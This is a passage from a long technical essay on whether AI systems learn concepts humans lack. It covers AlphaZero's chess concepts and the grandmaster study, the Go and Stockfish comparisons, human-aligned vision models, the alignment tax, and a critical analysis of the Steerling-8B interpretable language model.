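One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on a certain concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. If Black then attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that the pawn is on h6.

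This seemingly tiny difference matters a few moves later. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. If the pawn is on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but if it is still on h7, White is losing.

In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king. In one line it later gives that pawn away. The grandmaster could explain much of this in familiar terms (the queen move stops a black knight from advancing and protects a pawn) but called the pawn push "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as the use of tactical threats for long-term goals, often to improve piece placement. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

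Other concepts are just as hard to put into words. In one position, White's queen and rooks threaten the black king, and most players would keep attacking. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers loosely describe this concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and they warn that any such description oversimplifies it.

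The five concepts on which scores stayed level or fell may be beyond grandmasters' grasp, or they may just take more study to learn. Each phase had only four puzzles, so one unusually hard puzzle could cancel a small gain. Schut and colleagues mention puzzle difficulty, overthinking and how teachable the concept is as possible causes. They also gave the players a fixed amount of time, and think that unlimited time might have led to deeper insights.

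### What else could explain the gain

The grandmaster study had no control group, whereas the pupil networks were compared with copies that learned from random positions. A comparable test for people would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then give them the same final puzzles. The players may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves rather than because they had learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway, so they are harder to prime. This is plausible but untested.

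The puzzles before and after were also different. They were assigned to the phases at random, but with 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

The scoring also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which rewards agreeing with AlphaZero, and that isn't always the same as playing well. In one puzzle from the preprint by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero moved a bishop to f5 and the grandmaster preferred h5. AlphaZero's own line ends in a roughly equal position, so if h5 would also have kept the balance, the grandmaster was marked down for a difference in taste.

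Separately trained versions of AlphaZero can also favor different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the runs in a famous opening where experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave 86% or more to the alternative. These are probabilities before any search, so the final moves may differ less. Still, a player could choose the reply that two versions favor and be marked wrong when scored against the other two.

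The filters also limit what we can conclude. Grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to a neural network and that were single sparse directions in AlphaZero's activations. The study did not search for concepts with a more complicated form. Its results can therefore support the claim that some machine concepts are learnable, but we can't use them to determine what fraction of M−H is learnable or whether alien concepts exist.

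It is also unclear what belonged to H when the study took place. AlphaZero's games had been available to chess players for years, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* notes that experts had already adopted some of its ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a similar improvement among Go players after AlphaGo. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names Kramnik as one of the four participants, and he had already studied AlphaZero closely for the earlier paper. Such experience would probably have raised the scores before the lesson and left less room for improvement.

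### New concepts, old ones reweighted, or more calculation?

Even if the grandmasters did learn something specific to the puzzles, it might not be a new concept. Schut and colleagues place the concepts "at the frontier of human understanding" in their abstract, which is weaker than claiming they lie beyond it.

The Lichess post favours calculation as the explanation. Provoking a pawn to advance is an old idea, but a grandmaster who knows it may still reject the bishop move if they miss one critical reply several moves later. On this view, AlphaZero finds the move because it calculates further ahead, and the concept is already in M∩H.

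This explains the bishop puzzle well, but it doesn't easily explain the improvement on new puzzles. A dozen solved examples won't make a world champion calculate much deeper, but they could teach a player which odd-looking moves deserve a closer look. That would be useful knowledge, even if it is closer to a habit of attention than to a concept.

The distinction between knowledge and calculation also applies within the network. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take the black queen as part of an exchange. The network seemed to have taken the capture into account before it happened.

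*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies look-ahead in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network receives one position and does no search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. So a vector found in AlphaZero's activations could encode a general principle, the result of looking ahead, or a mixture of the two.

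Calculation probably also explains part of the gap between weaker and stronger human players. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined Maia-3, a model that imitates human play at different levels. At higher skill settings, the model relied on deeper layers, which the paper compares with evidence that experts plan further ahead than novices.

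Schut and colleagues lean towards the reweighting explanation. They observe that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break the usual rules, and conjecture that people have stronger prior beliefs about which concepts matter in which positions. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

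The researchers also fitted graphs that link each new concept to human ones, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together, and these graphs support the same conclusion. The concept in the bishop puzzle has positive links to "space" (control of territory) and "recapture" (winning back material). The researchers suggest that the plan gains space and later regains material. But the links don't measure how much of the new concept the human ones explain.

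Such a measurement is possible in principle. Let s be the direction for space and m the direction for material, and suppose the new concept is v = 0.8s − 0.6m. For any position with activations z,

v · z = 0.8(s · z) − 0.6(m · z),

so anyone who can read the two familiar scores can compute the new one. Only the weights are new. If part of v lies outside every direction that stands for a human concept, no weighted sum of the familiar scores will reproduce it. Even then, the extra part might be a more complicated combination, such as a score that is high only when space and king safety are both high. A good test would try to predict the new concept from human concepts with a flexible model, and then check whether the unpredictable part helps to explain AlphaZero's moves. The novelty filter doesn't do this, because it compares the concepts with human games and not with human concepts.

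Schut and colleagues' definition of M−H would include even a reweighting of human concepts, but the difference between reweighted and new concepts matters more for the dilemma. If AlphaZero's advantage lay in unusual combinations of human concepts, a bottleneck model with a complete enough list of concepts could in principle learn those combinations too, without losing anything. The first horn holds only if some concepts can't be replaced by any combination of human ones, and the grandmaster study doesn't show that AlphaZero has such concepts.

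Later work has described more of what happens inside strong engines. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of Leela's network with simpler, sparse components that capture its main computation. In a detailed case study, they traced pathways that corresponded to recognisable tactical considerations, which they could verify. The case study shows how much familiar chess a strong network can contain, but it can't rule out unfamiliar concepts elsewhere in the network.

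Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test whether moves can be explained in words. They score an explanation of a move by how well the motifs it describes carry over to new positions. Language models did poorly when asked directly for explanations, and often relied on surface features of the board. Their method, BinProp, has the models look for properties that appear after one move but not after another, much as Schut and colleagues contrast preferred and inferior lines. BinProp nearly tripled the average score and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

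If an explanation in ordinary chess language predicts what matters in positions it wasn't written for, that language can express at least part of the idea behind the move. But the predictions are scored automatically, so the score can't show whether a grandmaster would learn anything from the explanation or already knew the idea.

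## Does human knowledge hold strong systems back?

Human knowledge can hold strong systems back. The clearest evidence comes from Go and chess, where programs that had to copy human moves or follow a human formula lost to programs that didn't. But aligning part of a representation is a looser constraint, and vision models often do better when they resemble people, especially when they have few examples to learn from.

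### Go with and without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. It had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and trained without any human games.

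They also trained a second network with the same architecture on human games. Like AlphaZero's network, both return move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win, and training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual winner, a runs over the possible moves, θ stands for the weights and c is a small constant. (The human-trained network gave the first term a hundredth of the weight.) The main difference is in the target π. For the human-trained network, π is 1 for the move the player chose and 0 for all others. For AlphaGo Zero, π comes from a tree search, which usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone.

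Training a network to copy human moves penalises any improvement on them. Suppose 90% of players choose move A in some position and 10% choose move B, which is better. The human-trained network scores best in training by giving A a probability of 90%, however good B is. In self-play, the search can show that B wins more often, and the next round of training then makes B more likely.

After three days of training, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional moves and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-play program was the stronger player within the first 24 hours. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207, although the comparison is reversed in one sentence of the manuscript.

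The human-trained network may be weak partly because it learned from amateur games. AlphaGo Zero did not steadily move away from human play as it got stronger. After 40 days of self-play, a network twice as deep predicted 51.3% of professional moves, slightly more than the smaller network did.

The best measure of the gap in playing strength comes from comparing AlphaGo Master with AlphaGo Zero. Master used the same self-play method as Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs, as well as quick simulated games that helped it judge positions. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so its human starting point did not confine it to human level. In a tournament between programs, Master was rated 4,858 Elo and the larger AlphaGo Zero 5,185. That 327-point gap implies that Zero should score about 87% against Master, and Zero won 89 of 100 games in a direct match. The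 match result doesn't establish which of Master's human-derived components held it back, or whether other differences in training contributed.

Zero's 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol is better known, and Google DeepMind (2017) highlighted it in its announcement. The win is weaker evidence about whether human knowledge holds systems back, because Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on identical data, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

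AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human ideas about Go, including common corner sequences, and later favored variations that professionals hadn't known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early. Teaching it about ladders would presumably have saved some training time. Its designers did build in the rules and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, but this knowledge is exactly true, so it can't mislead the program.

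### Stockfish drops its formula

The chess engine Stockfish allows a similar comparison for explicit human concepts. For years it scored positions with a hand-written formula, and a search used these scores to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues took many of the concepts they looked for in AlphaZero from an early version of this formula.

On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that computes the score from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the formula. The network gained 92.8 Elo (plus or minus 2.1) over 60,000 games, taking 63% of the points, and 89.5 Elo (plus or minus 2.0) over 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version, though other tuning contributed.

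The developers kept the formula for certain positions until July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons for deleting it. They had hoped the formula might supply useful inputs to the network, but this "did not materialize". Deleting it lowered the engine's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. This small loss was due to speed, because the formula was faster, though less accurate, when one side was far ahead in material. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, appeared in February 2024.

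Stockfish has since reintroduced human ideas as inputs to its network. In 2026, Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo, but each included many other changes, so we can't tell how much the new inputs helped. These inputs give the network information that people consider important, but training determines how much that information affects its evaluations.

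### How tight is the constraint?

Copying human moves constrains a network's output, and a hand-written formula constrains every step of the calculation. Similarity training fixes neither the output nor the steps. For example, the gLocal transform left most of the smaller directions roughly unchanged, so a later classifier could still use them. A concept bottleneck is stricter than similarity training, but it can still learn its own way of combining the named variables.

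Stockfish's network may have gained 90 points by combining familiar concepts more flexibly than the formula did. That would be reweighting, which Schut and colleagues also suspect in AlphaZero. The Stockfish result therefore doesn't show that the network has concepts people lack.

However, similarity training can also change models substantially. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared models' similarities for the 1,854 THINGS photographs before and after fitting the models to odd-one-out answers. The correlations between different models were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards, so the models had lost much of what made them different. Some of those differences may have been useful knowledge, and others just quirks of training.

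A more direct test would be to train a Go network on game results while also rewarding it for representing human concepts, and measure how its rating changes as that reward increases.

### A U-shaped relationship

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that similarity to people matters most when a model has few examples. For example, a 16th-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist's experiment would learn little from it, because the two represent the same materials in very different ways.

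Their mathematical argument treats teaching as sending messages over a noisy channel. Alice sees a new object and wants to tell Bob where it belongs among objects they both know. She can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the duck than to the vase?" Let ε be the probability that the answer is reversed in Bob's representation. Each answer then carries

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

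bits of useful information, and the number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C. If they always agree, C is 1. If they disagree 10% of the time, Bob needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and at 30% he needs 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers tell him nothing. Beyond that point things improve again, because if Bob knows that 90% of the answers are reversed, he can flip them all and be wrong only 10% of the time. Learning should therefore be fastest at very high or very low alignment.

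Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They trained classifiers on each model's representations with 1 to 80 examples per class, and found that models with high or low alignment did better than models in between. The relationship remained after they corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Tests on unusual images, without that correction, gave a similar pattern:

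| Images | Five most aligned models | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that often fool models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example when the test images resembled those used to measure alignment. It explained less for pictures of clothing, and less still for handwritten digits. These results use one of three measures of alignment, but the order is the same with the other two.

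The theory explains the benefit of high alignment better than the benefit of low alignment. It predicts that models learn worst at 50% agreement with people, but the researchers tested for a U-shape by measuring how far each model's alignment was from the average. A model can be far below average and still agree with people more than half the time, in which case Bob would gain nothing by flipping the answers. Some models may instead have learned useful features that people don't rely on. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

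The study also compared existing models without changing their alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that increasing a model's alignment could hurt it if it moves into the middle range. That is a reasonable concern, but a model trained towards human judgments won't necessarily become like the mid-range models in their sample.

### Some visual tasks gain and others lose

Sundaram and colleagues did change the models, fine-tuning several on NIGHTS, a set of about 20,000 image triplets in which people judge which of two pictures looks more like a third. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets on which all 6 to 10 judges agreed.

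The aligned models did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth, and 16 of 20 on dividing an image into its parts. They were also consistently better at matching customers' photographs of clothes to a shop's pictures. But they mostly got worse at classifying ordinary photographs, and the results on satellite and microscope images were mixed. The researchers suggest that NIGHTS hurts fine-grained classification because two pictures can look alike to people and still belong to different categories.

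The kind of judgment also matters. Training on the same number of THINGS triplets made counting and clothes-matching worse, perhaps because knowing an object's broad category doesn't help much with counting objects or telling one jacket from another. But AligNet, whose teacher was fitted to THINGS, improved learning from one example. Too much training can also hurt. Training on NIGHTS quickly improved clothes-matching, but performance began to fall after about 1,000 steps. It still stayed above the original model's.

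*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 vision models on how they group visual elements, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Of those 34, 30 made errors that matched people's less closely than people's errors match one another. The other four, all closed commercial models, were about as consistent with people as people are with each other. So superhuman accuracy on these tasks usually comes with errors that are less human-like, but doesn't require them. However, similar errors don't prove similar representations, and the study didn't align any of the models.

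### When human structure helps

A simple calculation accounts for much of this evidence. Suppose a model has to estimate how strongly some feather pattern indicates a species. The true weight is w*, but people would give it a weight of h, so they are off by δ = h − w*. Each of n examples provides a noisy measurement yᵢ of the true weight, with variance σ². Training chooses w to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w)² + λ(w − h)²,

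where λ sets how strongly the human view pulls on the estimate. The expected squared error is

(nσ² + λ²δ²) / (n + λ)².

Without the human view, it is σ²/n. Comparing the two shows that human guidance helps exactly when

δ² < σ²(1/n + 2/λ).

If λ is so large that the model must use the human value, the condition becomes δ² < σ²/n. Human structure then helps when people are nearly right or examples are few, and hurts when people are wrong and examples are plentiful. The table shows the expected squared error when σ is 1 and the gentler pull has λ = 10:

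| Human view off by | Examples | No human view | Human value fixed | Gentle pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A fixed human value sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. If λ stays constant, a gentle pull toward the human value does harm only while data are scarce, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. If λ grows in proportion to n, some of the harm remains, and when λ equals n the error levels off at δ²/4. Training that adds a human-agreement term for every example, as joint concept bottlenecks do, could behave this way wherever the human labels are misleading.

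AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, so it had plenty of data and little need for human knowledge. The human-trained network was trained to match human moves, even poor ones. Master also started from human moves, but later training could change what it had learned from them, which may be why it ended up far above human level. People's judgments contain the information needed for counting, but they can group the wrong images together in fine-grained classification.

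The calculation doesn't explain why models with low alignment beat average ones. It also treats one weight in isolation, while a real network may need the same directions for several tasks. More data help a model go beyond people only if the correct answers come from a source other than people, such as game results or laboratory measurements. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding and drug design as areas where human representations may not help and models should instead match the laws that govern the system.

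### Would developers accept the cost?

Suppose one developer keeps a constraint that makes its models easier to understand but weaker, while a rival drops it. The rival can sell a better model for the same price, or an equally good one for less. Customers and investors may then move to the rival, which pressures the first developer to drop the constraint too. AI safety writers call such a cost an alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making AI aligned compared with unaligned AI. "Aligned" there refers to a system's goals, but the same reasoning applies to an interpretability constraint.

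Stockfish is a small example of this pressure. Its developers deleted the formula for reasons of playing strength and code maintenance, and they didn't count the fact that people could read it as a reason to keep it. But nobody's safety depended on the formula, so this is weak evidence of what developers would do when the stakes are high.

The argument depends on how much extra compute the constraint requires as models scale. It might require 20% more at every scale, or it might slow the rate at which error falls. Suppose an unconstrained model's error falls as C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, and a constrained model's error falls as C^−0.045, with C measured so that the two are equally good at C = 1. The constrained developer then needs C^1.11 to match a rival that uses C. That is about 2.2 times as much compute when C is a thousand, and 4.6 times as much when C is a million. Scaling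 results for Steerling-8B, a language model built on named concepts, offer some evidence on which pattern is more realistic.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes an economic model with a similar feature. Developers divide their spending between safety, which affects the chance of disaster, and performance, which affects how well they compete. Safety may become more expensive as performance rises, and the outcome depends critically on how fast this happens.

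Timing can matter as well as price. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* describes a scenario in which one project's system improves so quickly that control of the future goes mainly to whoever is first. Even a short delay could then decide the outcome, though a developer in a slower market might survive being a few months behind.

A modest loss of performance need not rule out the constraint, because developers already give up some performance for other reasons. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that developers will sacrifice a limited amount of usefulness for safety and will look for ways to sacrifice as little as possible, though it notes that they don't always choose this way. A constraint that makes errors easier to find might also offset some of the loss, for instance by making the system acceptable to a hospital that won't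 buy one it can't check.

Governments can also require the constraint. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* compares this with environmental and consumer protection, where rules made companies pay for preventing harm. If every competitor has to pay the same cost, none can gain an advantage by avoiding it, although developers outside the rule's reach still could. The writer Scott Alexander estimates that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to training costs, according to a summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. That estimate is for safety regulation in general, and a rule about a model's internal representations could cost much more.

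Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes between paying an alignment tax and reducing it. The calculation above suggests that letting the evidence override the human view is one way to reduce the tax for human-aligned representations. Paying the tax won't always work, because if a model must use a human concept that is wrong, extra compute can't remove the resulting error. But a model that is free to override human concepts may also rely on something its overseers can't read, so reducing the tax can increase that risk.

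## Can a language model be built on named concepts without falling behind?

So far, developers have only partly managed to build a competitive language model on named concepts. Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 named concepts built into its last step, scores about 11% below the average of six comparable models that needed 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. But its design also lets it use information that no named concept describes, and a smaller version did worse when its developers limited this. The published results therefore can't show how much performance a language model would lose if it were restricted to human concepts.

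Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, announced the model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026). The fullest account is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The Guide Labs team wrote it, so most of the evidence is a developer's assessment of its own product. Outsiders can run the model, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes doing so on a local machine. But Guide Labs did not release the training code, which makes the scaling experiment hard to repeat.

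### How the model splits its last representation

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it is trained to fill in randomly masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the position where it is most confident.

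At each position, 32 layers of computation produce a final representation h, a vector of 4,096 activations. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to an output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each known concept. The weights are activations between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. The model computes u in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which it learns without labels. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts contribute to k at any position, and only the 128 strongest unknown concepts contribute to u. The residual ε is what remains, h − k − u.

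Because the output layer is linear, a token's logit is the sum of the contributions from each active concept and the residual term. If the model is completing a sentence about a bird with a long curved beak, the logit for "curlew" might be 4.5, with 3 from a known concept for wading birds, 1 from an unknown concept and 0.5 from the residual term. These contributions are exact, whereas a probe can only suggest that a model might be using a concept.

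### Where the names come from

Madsen and colleagues automated the labelling of the 11 billion passages in the training data. A language model first attached short tags to 44 million passages from a sample of 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. The team sorted these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the full training data.

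People checked only small samples. In one study, nine people saw the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts and tried to name the concept. They judged the words to form a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or lower.

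So the machine names concepts about as well as people do. But the study doesn't test whether the labels on individual passages are right, and Steerling-8B learned from those labels. On passages the labelling model had not trained on, an automated judge gave its labels an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the labels in the original sample.

The concepts are also mostly topics. Science accounts for 38% of them, and about 80 are for tone. Knowing a passage's topic is often not enough to explain why the model chose a particular word. For example, a concept for chess openings could raise the logits of both good and bad moves.

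### What training rewards

During pretraining, the model minimises the sum of four errors, all with equal weight. The first is the ordinary error in predicting masked tokens.

The second, the concept loss, measures how well the known activations match the labels. A label applies to a whole passage without saying which tokens express the concept, so training combines the activations kₜ at the masked tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once:

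1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If the activations at three masked tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training pushes this towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 otherwise.

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever part of h the known concepts leave out. If they did so perfectly, the residual term would be zero. The last, an independence loss, penalises linear correlation between k and u so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones, but it can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation even though x determines x².

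Training also randomly sets some of the residual term's values to zero (dropout), at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in a shorter second stage. This encourages the model to rely on the concepts, because a model that keeps essential information in the residual term will make more mistakes when dropout removes it.

In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses change only the part of the model that computes the unknown concepts. The other two losses train the 32 layers before the split, but don't require those layers' intermediate steps to correspond to concepts. This may be one reason the concept module reduces performance only slightly.

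### Do the concepts drive the output?

A LessWrong comment titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The algebra gives this some support. If we substitute the definition of ε into the split, we get

k + u + (h − k − u) = h,

so the output layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without any concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which diagrams the model step by step, likewise shows it subtracting the concept information and then adding it back. If the finished model gave the wading-bird concept too low an activation, the residual term would make up the difference and every logit would stay the same.

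Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the constraint when it describes the concept module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Predictions can also go through unlabelled concepts and the residual term. The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues did have such a bottleneck, because it had to predict the species from its 112 attribute scores alone.

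There is some evidence that the named directions can influence what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's activations while it wrote, and an automated judge scored how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. For the pretrained model, the average score was 0.03 without the intervention and 1.07 with it. The score with the intervention rose to 1.25 after further training that included practice at responding to such interventions. Describing the concept in the pretrained model's prompt instead scored 0.91 and produced better writing. But adding the directions changes the layers before the split, so these results don't show that the activations reported in a normal run caused the output.

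A more revealing experiment removed the residual term from a version with about 1.5 billion parameters, so the output layer received only k + u and every prediction had to go through the concepts. The model's prediction error was higher from the beginning and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual term, partly because they didn't know how this gap would grow in larger models. The model evidently relied on the term, although Guide Labs calls it a "small correction term" in its software documentation.

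Some of that loss may come from how the model stores its unknown concepts. To save memory, it builds all 101,196 of their directions from 256 basic ones, so u can vary in at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of h. In a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues stored every direction in full, and the concepts' share of the output rose from about 80% to 90%. A better set of unknown concepts might therefore have made the residual term easier to remove.

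The experiment also kept the unknown concepts. The first horn of the dilemma concerns a model limited to human concepts, which here would mean sending only k to the output layer. None of the paper's seven pretraining ablations tests this. Performance fell even with the unknown concepts available, so the stricter limit would probably lower it further, at least with this list of concepts.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

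Madsen and colleagues trained two types of model, ordinary left-to-right language models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each type they set four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, with fewer tokens for the larger models. They found the size with the lowest error at each budget, then fitted the curve

L = a · C^α,

where L is that lowest error and C is the compute. A more negative α means that the error falls faster as compute grows. They fitted a similar curve for the best model size, and estimated a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. The table gives their results with 90% intervals.

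| Model | Exponent for error | Exponent for best size | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

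(The 0.686 comes from the text of an appendix, where a table gives 0.503 instead.)

The paper concludes that the concept module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset and imposes no "scaling tax". But even a fixed shift in an exponent has an effect that compounds as compute grows. In the earlier example of two rival developers, an exponent difference of only 0.005 meant that one needed 4.6 times as much compute as the other at the largest scale.

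Here the shift favours the models with concepts. Taken literally, the curves mean that these models improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. Their estimated floors are also lower, although a constraint shouldn't make a model better with unlimited data and parameters.

Madsen and colleagues have a more plausible explanation for the steeper curves. Every model has the same list of concepts, so the concept module takes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. It makes up 89% of the smallest model, which is a severe handicap, but about 5% of the largest and about 4% of Steerling-8B. As the handicap shrinks, the error falls faster than it otherwise would.

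This explanation also weakens the main claim. A penalty that shrinks as models grow can mask another that increases. The exponents shifted by 0.010 and 0.019, so a growing penalty of 0.005 could easily go undetected. A better experiment would enlarge the concept list along with the model, or leave out the model sizes where the concept module dominates.

The experiment covers a narrower range of compute than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. For models with concepts, the largest compute budget was 31 times the smallest. Steerling-8B used about 246 times that largest budget, so its result depends on a long extrapolation.

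The forecast was fairly good. Using only the smaller models, the team's preferred formula predicted an error of 2.61, and the actual error was 2.72. This means Steerling-8B gave the correct tokens about 10% lower probability than expected. The simple curve above was much further off, predicting 2.25. But even at the small models' steep rate of improvement, closing the 0.11 gap would take about 1.8 times as much compute. A penalty of that size would matter to a developer, and the forecast isn't accurate enough to rule it out. Steerling-8B also used a different mix of data and a different masking schedule, which may explain some of the gap.

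Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models. The most direct test would compare it with the same 8-billion-parameter model trained without the concept module, but they don't run that test.

They also expect the module's share of the parameters to fall below 1% in the largest models, but this assumes that the list of concepts doesn't grow, and they hope to expand it to millions. In the current design, each known concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million concepts would add about 8.2 billion parameters and double the size of the model. Compressing the directions, as the model already does for unknown concepts, would add fewer parameters but might push more information into the residual term.

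### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

The table shows average benchmark scores for the base models, which only continue text, and for versions that had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | Not compared |
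| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The 11% shortfall is measured against the six other base models, which average 57.8%. The gap widens to 26% after instruction training, when the other models average 45.4%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Steerling-8B's base model scored 46.4% and LLaMA3 scored 65.4%.

We can't tell from these figures how much the concepts themselves hurt performance. The other models had more compute, which accounts for some of their lead. Steerling-8B's developers also made mistakes in pretraining that had little to do with interpretability. They masked too many tokens late in the run, and the MMLU score fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The data also contained little mathematics and code. Further training on 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage.

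The comparison is with small open models, so it gives little evidence about whether a model with named concepts could keep up with the strongest systems. Like the bird and x-ray tasks, the tests also cover only things people already know, so we can't tell from them what would happen to superhuman concepts.

### What the coverage figure counts

Steerling-8B's coverage, which the paper calls concept contribution, is 0.876. For a given token, let K, U and R be the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual term to its logit. Coverage is

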